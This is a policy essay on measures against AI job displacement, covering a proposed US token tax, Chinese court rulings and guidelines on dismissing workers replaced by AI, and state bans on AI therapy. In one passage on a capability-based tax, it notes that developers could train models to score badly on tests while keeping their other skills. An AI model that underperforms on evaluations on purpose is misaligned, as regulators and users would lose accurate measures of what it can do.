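Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that slowing AI and raising money are conflicting aims. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. The Casar bill's tax of 2 or 3 percent is clearly of the second kind. If use fell by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, a 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI use would cut use by about $3 billion, which is small compared with the growth its supporters expect. The uncertain South Korean estimate for robots would imply a far larger fall.

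Falling prices would weaken the tax further. If the price of having a model do a given task halved every year, a 3 percent tax would delay the drop in price by about 16 days.

The same low rate would also do little damage. Economists estimate the benefit lost to a small tax as roughly half the tax rate times the value of the use it prevents. For the 3 percent tax above, that is 0.5 × 3 percent × $3 billion, or $45 million, compared with nearly $3 billion of revenue. The loss grows with the square of the rate. By the same rough arithmetic, a 45 percent tax would prevent $45 billion of use and lose about $10 billion of benefit, so using the tax to slow AI substantially would mean accepting a substantial loss of productivity.

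A tax on every token also applies to uses that help workers. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that AI sometimes substitutes for labor and sometimes complements it, in ways that will keep changing. A model that helps a claims handler spot fraud uses tokens, as does one that replaces her. Casar's open-weight rule is at least meant to distinguish between these uses, but the main tax on hosted models is not.

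Many critics of the tax would rather redistribute by other means. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a specific AI tax to do far less than its supporters hope, and would change how capital in general is taxed. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants to tax more of the wealth that AI creates, either as that wealth grows or when heirs receive it. The Tax Foundation, which usually favors lower taxes, prefers to tax the profits from AI. These groups disagree about how much to tax the rich, but all would tax the gains from AI without a special tax on using AI models.

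Casar answers that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow with AI use. The tax would also raise revenue before AI companies become profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax while they lose money, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. But the corporate tax would still apply to the extra profit an insurer makes by cutting its wage bill with AI.

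Ramzanali also cites an estimate by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, which AI could erode. According to the Tax Foundation, Korinek and Lockwood have advocated a range of taxes that includes one on generating tokens. The case for a token tax is stronger if Congress cannot pass broader reforms of capital taxation, which it has often failed to do.

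### Redefined tokens, foreign servers and free models

A token has no fixed size. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) how anyone would identify one. If the tax were a fixed amount per million tokens, a developer could halve what it owes by switching to tokens twice as long. Casar's bill instead taxes the tokens' market value. The switch would not reduce that tax, because each token would be worth twice as much.

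Bundling is a more promising way to avoid the tax. Suppose a company sells office software with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month and declares that only $2 of the price is for AI. The 3 percent tax on that $2 is 6 cents. But if a typical customer uses $10 worth of tokens a month, the token charge is 20 cents, and the company owes that instead. Charging the larger amount limits what a seller can gain by shifting revenue from AI to other products, as long as the tax authority can check how many tokens customers used and what they were worth. In May, Casar suggested computing power as a second measure, which would be harder to relabel, but the bill uses revenue.

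Some taxes would be easier to avoid by moving abroad than others. A tax on data centers depends on where the servers are, so a developer can avoid it by building elsewhere. The Tax Foundation raised this objection to proposals to end US tax breaks for data centers. A tax on sales to US customers would still apply if the servers moved to Canada. The European Union already collects value-added tax on digital services from foreign sellers by requiring them to register. The United States could do the same with large AI providers, though small ones would be harder to find.

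An insurer could also buy finished claims decisions from a firm in another country. That firm could run the models itself and bill for the claims it handled, without listing tokens on the invoice. To tax this, the US government would need to know how much AI the firm used, and the firm would have no reason to disclose it.

Self-hosted open-weight models leave the least evidence of use, because there is no sale or bill and only the firm's own records show how much it used the model. *When AI Models Become Commodities* (Crutchfield, 2026) describes a legal-technology company that develops its software with an open-weight model on its own machines and therefore pays for no tokens. CaseMark, another legal-technology company, says about two thirds of its inference runs on open-weight models, largely to protect client confidentiality. Such firms have reasons to host their own models even without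 a tax.

The government could instead tax the hardware. Ramzanali lists taxes on cloud computing and on computer equipment as options, and both would cover self-hosted models. They would also apply to weather forecasting, film effects and every other heavy use of computers.

Avoidance by these routes is a modest problem for a tax meant to raise money, but it becomes serious at rates high enough to slow adoption. An insurer that spends $1 million a year on hosted models would pay about $30,000 more under a 3 percent tax, less than the salary of one engineer to run its own system. At 45 percent it would pay $450,000 more, and self-hosting would start to look attractive.

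### Higher rates for more capable models

Casar's bill charges the same percentage for weak and strong models. A capability-gated tax would charge more for stronger ones, for example 2 percent for a model that can draft letters and 30 percent for one that can run a claims department alone. This would keep simple, helpful tools cheap while slowing the spread of the systems most likely to replace whole jobs. It might also appeal to people worried about loss of control, since it would discourage use of the most capable models. It would still target deployment rather than development, because a developer could train such a model and use it internally without selling it.

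To set the rate, the government would have to measure capability, and each of the obvious measures has a flaw. The first is a score on standard tests. If the rate jumped from 2 to 30 percent at a score of 80, a developer would have a strong incentive to release a model that scores 79, or to train a model to do badly on the tests while keeping its other skills. A rate that rose gradually would weaken this incentive but not remove it. The same model's score can also vary widely depending on how long it works on a problem and which tools it has, so the test might be a poor measure of the version that customers use.

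Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, is easier to define and harder to fake. But it becomes a worse guide to capability each year as developers learn to train equally good models with less. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill for much less money. The Tax Policy Center notes that a tax on training compute itself has a similar weakness, because its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Price is a third possible measure, since stronger models usually cost more per token, and a percentage tax already collects more on expensive tokens. But competition can cut the price of a very capable model, which lowers its tax just as it becomes cheap enough to replace people.

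Even with a perfect measure, the government would have to choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one. With a fixed threshold, ordinary models would all cross into the top rate within a few years, and the tax would be high on nearly all AI. With a moving threshold, the top rate would apply only to the few most capable models at any time. Last year's models would move down to a lower rate but could still process claims just as well, so an insurer could wait a year and automate the same jobs at the lower rate.

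## China's limits on dismissing workers replaced by AI

Chinese courts and arbitrators have applied a labor law older than today's language models in ways that make it more expensive to dismiss workers replaced by AI. A token tax would instead raise the price of AI itself. In guidelines issued in October 2026, the central government also asked officials and companies to limit job losses.

### The Hangzhou case

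In November 2022, a man identified by the court only as Zhou became a quality supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. His job included matching users' questions with language models and filtering out illegal or private material, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. The models later took over this checking. The company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent pay cut, and he refused. It dismissed him in January 2025, citing reorganization and a reduced need for staff.

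Zhou went to arbitration and won. The company sued in a district court, lost, and lost again on appeal at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. That court published the case on April 28, 2026, shortly before International Workers' Day.

The published sums are hard to reconcile. eHangzhou reports that the company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, but *From "Human–Machine Rivalry" to "Human–Machine Collaboration"* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the court's award at just over 260,000 yuan. Zhou is unlikely to have fought for more than a year to receive less than the offer, so the award was probably in addition to severance the company had already paid. A court in Guangzhou calculated compensation this way in a similar case.

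### A "major change in objective circumstances"

Chinese law lets an employer dismiss a worker who is not at fault only on certain grounds. Zhou's employer relied on a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. To use this ground, a company must show that the change made the contract impossible to carry out and that it tried to agree on new terms with the worker.

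The Hangzhou court rejected each of the company's arguments. It held that a major change typically means an event such as a relocation or merger, and that adopting AI did not qualify. It also found that the company had not shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

A Beijing arbitration panel had reasoned similarly about a worker who collected map data, in a case the city's labor bureau published in December 2025. The panel found that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive, and that dismissing the worker passed the risks of technological change on to him. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, reports that the panel contrasted this business choice with an uncontrollable event.

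An employer could object that companies also choose to relocate or merge. A stronger argument for the rulings is that a separate article of the law names "major technological innovation" as a ground for layoffs. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor whom Zhou Qian (2026) interviewed for *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Your Job?*, argues that replacement by AI belongs under that article and therefore cannot also count as a change in objective circumstances.

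Under the layoff provision, a company that wants to cut at least 20 people, or at least 10 percent of its staff, must explain its plans to the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead, hear their views and report the plan to the labor authorities. This gives employers a clearer legal path to replacing a group of workers with AI than to replacing one worker. But according to a lawyer in the same article, employers rarely use it for AI because the standards are unclear and the procedure is demanding.

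The rulings also leave room for exceptions. In the Guangzhou case, a company abolished the post of a graphic designer called Wei, arguing that AI could do the work. The company lost, partly because it still needed designers and could not prove that it had offered Wei another design job. Workers' Daily's *Is It Illegal to Lay Off Staff Because "AI Replaced the Job"?* (2026) quotes the judge, Chen Shiyuan, who said that replacement by AI could count as a major change if it were irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. As AI improves, companies may find it easier to argue that they had to adopt it, but harder to argue that this was unforeseeable.

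Courts and labor bureaus publish cases like these to guide later decisions, but the cases do not bind other Chinese courts as precedents would in the United States.

### The price of an unlawful dismissal

In practice, Chinese law works more like a charge for dismissing workers replaced by AI than a ban, despite the headline of Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026). Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. The worker can ask for the job back instead, but a court may refuse if the contract can no longer be carried out.

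Wei's employer had paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice. The court ordered it to pay about 35,000 more, a little over four months of Wei's salary. If AI did all of Wei's work at negligible cost, the company would recover that sum in less than five months. On the same assumption, Zhou's employer would recover his award of 260,000 yuan, more than ten months' pay, within a year.

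A charge of this size can save jobs where AI offers only a small or uncertain gain, but it gives much less protection where AI can do the whole job cheaply. The benefit to the worker may also be limited. The commentator Sikai (2026) reports in *Afraid to Lay Off, Unwilling to Hire* that Zhou had not found a new job more than a year later.

### The October 2026 guidelines

On October 23, 2026, China published an 18-point plan on AI and employment. The General Office of the State Council (2026) issued it to provincial governments and central ministries. Officials are expected to carry it out, but it is not a statute and gives workers no new right to sue. The table separates its main requirements from its recommendations.

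| Measure | Who would act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause large job losses, in fields with controls on market entry | Officials | Required |
| Assess job risks of AI projects in other fields | Officials | Depends on local conditions |
| Introduce AI first in hazardous and short-staffed work | Officials and companies | General aim, no quota |
| Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labor-intensive industries | Officials and companies | General aim, no fixed limit |
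| Tell affected workers in advance and help them change jobs | Companies | Encouraged |
| Pay unemployment insurance promptly and in full to eligible people | Officials | Required under existing rules |

The job-risk assessment comes closest to slowing deployment. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes it as a check before officials approve high-impact projects. If a project would destroy many jobs, the guidelines direct government departments to arrange help for the workers, but they do not require officials to reject the project. An insurer that rented a model to process claims might not need approval at all.

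The guidelines encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", which includes advance notice. They do not set the length of this period, fund wages during it, or allot new money for retraining. Unemployment insurance is already funded, but it pays only people who were insured in a previous job, so it does not help graduates who have not yet found a first job.

*China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that many Chinese economists doubt the country has the money for broad retraining or stronger social security. One proposal is "skills accounts" that the state, employers and workers would pay into. One economist warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years.

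There is also some doubt about which jobs workers should retrain for. The guidelines promote new occupations such as AI trainer, and state policy encourages retraining as data annotators, who label the examples models learn from. Some people in these jobs complain online about low pay and repetitive work. Zhou's job checking a model's answers was similar, and AI took it over within about two years.

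Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government information center, would go further than the guidelines. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei suggested regulating job displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. The reasoning resembles that behind a Pigouvian tax, and officials would have to measure the same uncertain costs.

### Contractors, vacancies and quiet cuts

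Employers can reduce their workforce without formally dismissing employees. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) describes a large internet company that ordered its staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. According to Liu, a contractor there, the company began quietly dropping contractors in March 2026. It also started hiring fewer graduates. Reuters found other Chinese companies making similarly small, quiet cuts.

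Contractors are easier to drop because they often work for an outside supplier, so the company can end its agreement with the supplier without dismissing anyone on its own payroll. Liu said that once people had written their working procedures into OpenClaw, their employer could basically fire them. Contractors therefore help automate their own work while having less legal protection than employees.

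Sikai calls the wider pattern "freeze, don't fire". When someone leaves, a manager asks the rest of the team to use AI to cover the work for three months before deciding whether to hire a replacement. This leaves no dismissal to challenge. A personnel manager at a large internet company told Zhang and colleagues that employers generally prefer to combine senior staff with AI, which does the simpler tasks that beginners used to learn on.

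Some companies still make large cuts openly. The Associated Press's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) describes a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked that question. Companies can also negotiate departures, because a worker who accepts a payment to leave has agreed to end the contract.

A hiring freeze reduces jobs only as fast as people leave. If an insurer with 100 claims handlers loses 10 percent of its remaining handlers each year and replaces none of them, 73 remain after three years and 59 after five. Dismissing 41 people at once would leave the same number of jobs. The freeze gives current staff several years to prepare, but it closes the occupation to newcomers immediately.

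### The cost to people not yet hired

Dismissal protection can discourage hiring because employers consider the cost of a later dismissal when deciding whether to hire. Suppose a Chinese insurer considers hiring a graduate at 10,000 yuan a month and sees an even chance that AI will take over the job after four years. A lawful dismissal would then cost four months' pay, or 40,000 yuan, and an unlawful one 80,000. The expected cost is 20,000 yuan if the dismissal is lawful and 40,000 if it is unlawful, so the rulings add 20,000 yuan to the expected cost of hiring the graduate, about 4 percent of four years' wages.

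The insurer can cancel an AI subscription without paying severance. Stronger dismissal protection therefore makes using AI for new work more attractive relative to hiring someone, even though it discourages the company from replacing current staff. The same rule could slow displacement in existing jobs and speed up AI adoption elsewhere in the company.

Some evidence of this comes from the United States, before language models. Starting in the 1970s, courts in many states recognized exceptions to employers' freedom to dismiss workers at will. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler used the different dates of these rulings to estimate their effects. They found that hiring and departures became less frequent and that factories used more capital per worker. But employment also grew strongly after the rulings, which the theory does not predict, and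 the economists called their findings tentative.

The evidence that the burden in China has shifted onto newcomers comes from interviews and commentary rather than from comparing protected and unprotected workers. Hiring may have slowed for other reasons, including weak consumer demand. It has also slowed for young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States, where employers can dismiss people easily. Sikai cites a Fortune report that 66 percent of chief executives at listed US companies planned to freeze or cut hiring in 2026. A 4 percent rise in expected hiring costs is too small to explain a general freeze on its own.

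Shi Guoqiang, the Hangzhou judge who handled Zhou's case, argued that owners and employees should share the gains from AI. Dismissal protection, however, shifts some of the burden to young people. Its supporters can accept this because young people can change occupation more easily than older workers, an argument also made for a temporary robot tax. But graduates can adapt only if other jobs are available. According to Farquharson, the number of graduates in China is still rising while their job opportunities shrink.

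### Faster adoption with fewer layoffs

China wants companies to keep adopting AI. The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets a target for the use of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 (State Council, 2025). The policy, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, also supports the data, computing power and research needed to build more capable models. US chip controls limit that effort.

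Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which the share of industrial companies using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower figure for AI use at the end of 2025, just over 30 percent, but it covers a different group of companies, manufacturers above a certain size.

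The October guidelines are more cautious than the AI+ policy. According to Farquharson, their direct call to slow adoption in some industries is new for such an authoritative body, but the government still strongly favors spreading AI. China is therefore trying to slow job loss while speeding up both deployment and development. Neither the court rulings nor the guidelines restrict the training of more capable models.

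### Disclosure laws in the United States

Several US states require companies to report AI's role in layoffs but still allow the layoffs. The oldest of these rules is New York's checkbox, which no employer ticked for AI in its first year. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers filing mass-layoff notices to disclose whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

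California's law takes effect in July 2027. Giella reports that it will require the state's employment department to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and to study how AI affects hiring. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a national version, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which has not become law. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

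These rules don't directly slow AI's development or spread, though a company might hesitate to cut jobs if it must publicly attribute the cuts to AI. If employers answer honestly, the rules could help governments decide whether stronger measures are needed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

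Chinese employers have a stronger reason than US employers to avoid citing AI when they dismiss workers. A US company that reports an AI-related layoff risks bad publicity, while a Chinese company that cites AI may have to pay double severance. If Chinese workers win these cases more reliably, employers are likely to mention AI less often, which will make it harder to tell how many jobs it has replaced.

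## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and the licensing of occupations

China's dismissal rules protect people who already have a job, but an employer willing to pay can still give the work to AI. Occupational licensing allows only licensed people to do a task, so an employer cannot give it to software, however well the software performs. This protects next year's graduates as well as current staff.

States began licensing doctors and lawyers long before AI, mainly to keep out unqualified people. Since only a person can hold such a license, the same rules can keep out software. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated in the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* that about a quarter of US jobs fall under some kind of professional licensing. In August 2025, Illinois explicitly barred AI from doing the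 work of a therapist.

### What only a licensed person may do

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering these services to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Under the act, licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counselors and music therapists.

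The Act also limits how these professionals may use AI in their own practices.

| Task | May AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments, process bills and insurance claims | Yes |
| Write therapy notes and keep records | Yes, but the client must consent in writing if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Draft a treatment plan | Only if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Make therapeutic decisions independently | No |
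| Communicate with clients to treat them | No |
| Detect emotions or mental states | No |

The therapist remains responsible for everything the AI produces. A therapist may approve a treatment plan that AI drafted but may not ask the AI whether a client sounds depressed, because the ban on detecting emotions has no exception for results that a therapist checks. The Act does not protect the clerk who handles the practice's insurance claims, because it lists claims processing among the tasks AI may do.

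The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support and public self-help materials. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* concludes that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal and that AI can still write advice in online health communities. The Act's definitions make both claims doubtful, because religious counseling must come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from people who have lived with mental illness or recovered from substance use. Software is more likely to qualify under the self-help exemption, which covers any public material that does not "purport to offer" therapy.

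The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. An app that held 1,000 conversations could owe up to $10 million if each conversation counts, but no more than $10,000 if the whole product counts once, which a company could treat as a routine business expense.

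### Patients and jobs

In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), IDFPR wrote that the law would shield patients from unregulated AI products and also protect the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members stand to gain from the ban, worked on the bill with the department and lawmakers. Both chambers passed it unanimously. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, Rinehart (2025) describes the law as a mix of legitimate safety concerns and economic protectionism.

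Some evidence supports the safety concern, even though the ban also serves an interest in protecting jobs. In a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, a chatbot recommended methamphetamine to a fictional recovering addict. When Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues posed as someone who had just lost a job and asked chatbots which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters, several simply listed bridges. Both studies date from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how late-2026 models behave.

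Therapists were not short of work when the law passed. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* reports that nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy have no access to it. The law therefore mostly protects jobs that AI might have taken later.

### The same conversation under another name

Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois soon after the law took effect. In a message to those users, its maker complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but left alone the general chatbots it had meant to regulate (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*).

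Earkick stayed in Illinois, but in September 2025 it changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive had earlier accepted the word "therapist" because it helped people find the app in searches. The new label may be enough to bring the app within the self-help exemption, depending on whether the department judges products by their advertising or by their conversations.

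ChatGPT never needed a new label, because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy and the Act's definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. A person who types "I can't sleep and I keep thinking about my divorce" into a general chatbot can get much the same reply as from a therapy app, and a strict regulator could argue that the reply is a service to improve mental health. Popular Science points out that the law does not penalize anyone for asking a chatbot for help.

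Enforcement depends on complaints, which works better for disputes between clients and human therapists than for private chats with a bot. Someone who finds the chatbot helpful has no reason to complain, and nobody else sees the conversation. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that there was probably no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support. Users can also get around a block like Ash's with software that hides their location, as Italians did when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy in 2023.

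The law may push people toward products less suited to therapy. A company that builds a therapy app and describes it as one has to leave Illinois or add licensed staff, while a general chatbot remains available to the same users.

### Few signs of enforcement, many similar laws

Illinois does not appear to have announced any fine or order under the Act by late 2026. The law's clearest known effect is that some companies withdrew or changed their advertising. None of the accounts of the law measures whether people in Illinois now confide in chatbots less.

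A difference-in-differences study could compare Illinois with a neighboring state that has no ban, such as Wisconsin. App downloads would be the easiest data to get, but a person who switched from Ash to ChatGPT would look like someone who had stopped using AI for therapy. To detect such switches, researchers would need data on what people in each state discuss with general chatbots, and the chatbot companies hold that data.

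Other states copied the approach before anyone knew whether it worked. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and five states that passed laws in 2026. Their rules differ considerably (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026; Moen, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, 2026). The table also includes Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them.

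| State | Start | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users tell them |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI presented as a therapist or programmed to provide mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | A licensed person must conduct therapy |
| Vermont | June 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently |
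| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | A licensed person must provide therapy |
| Colorado | August 2026 | A licensed person must provide therapy |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 (accounts differ) | A licensed person must conduct therapy |

Tennessee's rule is the easiest to enforce, because advertisements are public, and the easiest to satisfy, because a company only has to change its wording. Tennessee also lets individuals sue, according to Moen, while the Illinois Act does not.

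States can also use older laws to act against software that poses as a professional. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed doctor. A month later, Spotlight PA journalists looked at ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other sites still gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted. The lawsuit had evidently not deterred the rest of the industry, though a month is a short time in which to judge.

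California nearly joined the states with bans. Its legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Associations of therapists and psychologists and a health workers' union sponsored the bill, according to the legislature's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. He found its restrictions too broad, including a requirement that a professional directly approve the results of routine screening, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

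### What licensing does to prices and quality

Economists have studied licensing mostly by comparing US states that license an occupation with states that do not. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), estimated that licensing an occupation raised its wages by about 15 percent and reduced its employment by about 29 percent. Customers valued licensed workers more, which offset most of the higher price. For workers and customers together, the losses exceeded the gains in occupations that only some states license.

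Those are the occupations where the need for a license is most in doubt, so the result is weaker evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses. It may not fully apply to therapists either.

The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home services, such as plumbing and painting, and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition but not with more satisfied customers. However, customers can judge a painted wall better than they can judge medical care. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied US midwives between 1900 and 1940 and found that licensing them reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Licensing seems most useful where mistakes are serious and customers cannot anticipate them, as in the treatment of a suicidal person.

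These studies all concern rules that exclude less qualified people. Customers could lose more if rules exclude software, because a chatbot is far cheaper than even an unlicensed person and is available at any hour. But such rules could also prevent more harm, because one faulty model can give the same bad advice to thousands of people.

The best evidence that AI therapy can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Shastri describes the study as the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. People with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. But the trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and a person monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful. The result therefore supports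 supervised use but does not show how well an app would work without supervision.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab runs the Therabot research, objects that Illinois offers no clear way to prove an app safe and effective. A foreign-trained psychologist can get a license by meeting the state's requirements, but software can't qualify, whatever its results. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of the social workers' association, replies that offering a bot to someone with serious mental illness because therapists are scarce is a "privileged position". His reply is strong if the choice is between a bot and a therapist, but for someone who would otherwise get no help, the choice is between a bot and nothing, which is also the comparison the Therabot trial tested.

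### Someone who can lose a license

Supporters of licensing want a person to answer for each patient's care. Therapists who harm a client can lose their license and career, which gives every therapist a reason to be careful. A chatbot has no career to lose, and although the regulator can fine its maker, a fine may not change a large company's behavior much. The Consumer Federation of America, which campaigned for such laws, also objects that chatbots have impersonated licensed therapists and falsely promised confidentiality, which Illinois therapists are legally required to maintain.

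Mario Treto, the head of the Illinois department, also argued to Shastri that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". That is a claim about the AI of 2025, and the Act contains no date or test for reconsidering it. The argument from accountability, by contrast, would still apply to a chatbot that outperformed most therapists.

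A state could also hold companies accountable without requiring a human therapist, by making them liable for harm, requiring them to carry insurance, or licensing the software itself. Utah took a step in this direction by giving companies that file a safety policy for their mental health chatbots a defense if the state accuses them of breaking the law. This gives companies a reason to write down how they will protect users, but how much it protects users depends on whether anyone checks that companies follow their policies.

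### How much human work a signature preserves

Requiring a professional to approve AI's work preserves accountability but not necessarily jobs. Many US states license insurance adjusters, who investigate and settle claims. Suppose a state required a licensed adjuster to approve every decision on a claim. If settling a claim takes an adjuster an hour and checking an AI's draft takes six minutes, ten adjusters could approve as many claims as 100 settled before, and the other 90 could lose their jobs.

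Illinois's law protects more of therapists' work because it requires a person to hold the conversation. An hour of therapy still takes an hour of a therapist's time, so AI can save time only on work outside the sessions. If a therapist spends 25 hours a week with clients and 10 on paperwork, and AI halves the paperwork, the therapist could see clients for 30 hours, or 20 percent more. Where therapists are in short supply, this would mostly shorten waiting lists.

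California has chosen the weaker kind of rule for medicine. AB 1979, which Newsom signed the same day he vetoed SB 903, bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. But Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI system. A doctor who fears retaliation may approve whatever the hospital's software recommends, in which case requiring a human adds little safety. Another new California law, SB 947, extends the principle beyond licensed work. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes it as a ban on relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees.

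Some governments are loosening the rules instead. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the Food and Drug Administration authorized it.

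In 1999 a federal judge banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing legal documents, as unlicensed legal practice. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This ended the ban, though lawyers still needed a license. Licensing can slow the spread of AI only while legislators want it to, and cheap software gives the public a reason to ask for exceptions.

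### Permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars also need official permission to operate, and regulators have found that permission much easier to withdraw. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from running driverless cars on freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

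In an earlier case that went further, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business a year later.

These orders worked because police and passers-by can see a driverless car on a public road, and a single identifiable company with a permit controls the whole fleet. Waymo could not have kept its cars on the freeway by relabeling them, as Earkick relabeled its panda. To enforce an equally strict order against AI therapy, Illinois would have to know what its residents were typing into general chatbots on their phones, and few people who want therapy kept safe would want the state to read those conversations.

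A permit system also allows narrower restrictions than a ban. California could close freeways to Waymo while leaving city streets open, and it can reopen them when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, though that figure does not show whether the cars can handle the freeways closed to them. An AI therapy company with equally good results would have no permit to apply for in Illinois.

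## France's 35-hour week and shorter working time

Licensing reserves some tasks for people, while working-time laws limit how many hours each person works. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, hoping that employers would hire more people to cover the missing hours. Some politicians now propose a shorter week as a response to AI. But if weekly pay stays the same, each hour of human work becomes more expensive, which gives employers a reason to automate.

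### The work-sharing argument

If an insurer needs 4,000 hours of claims handling a week, it can employ 100 people for 40 hours each or 125 people for 32. Economists call spreading the same hours over more people work-sharing. Shortening the week adds 25 jobs only if the insurer still needs 4,000 hours when each hour costs more. It could instead raise premiums and lose customers, check claims less thoroughly, or buy software. It may also struggle to find 25 more people who can do the job.

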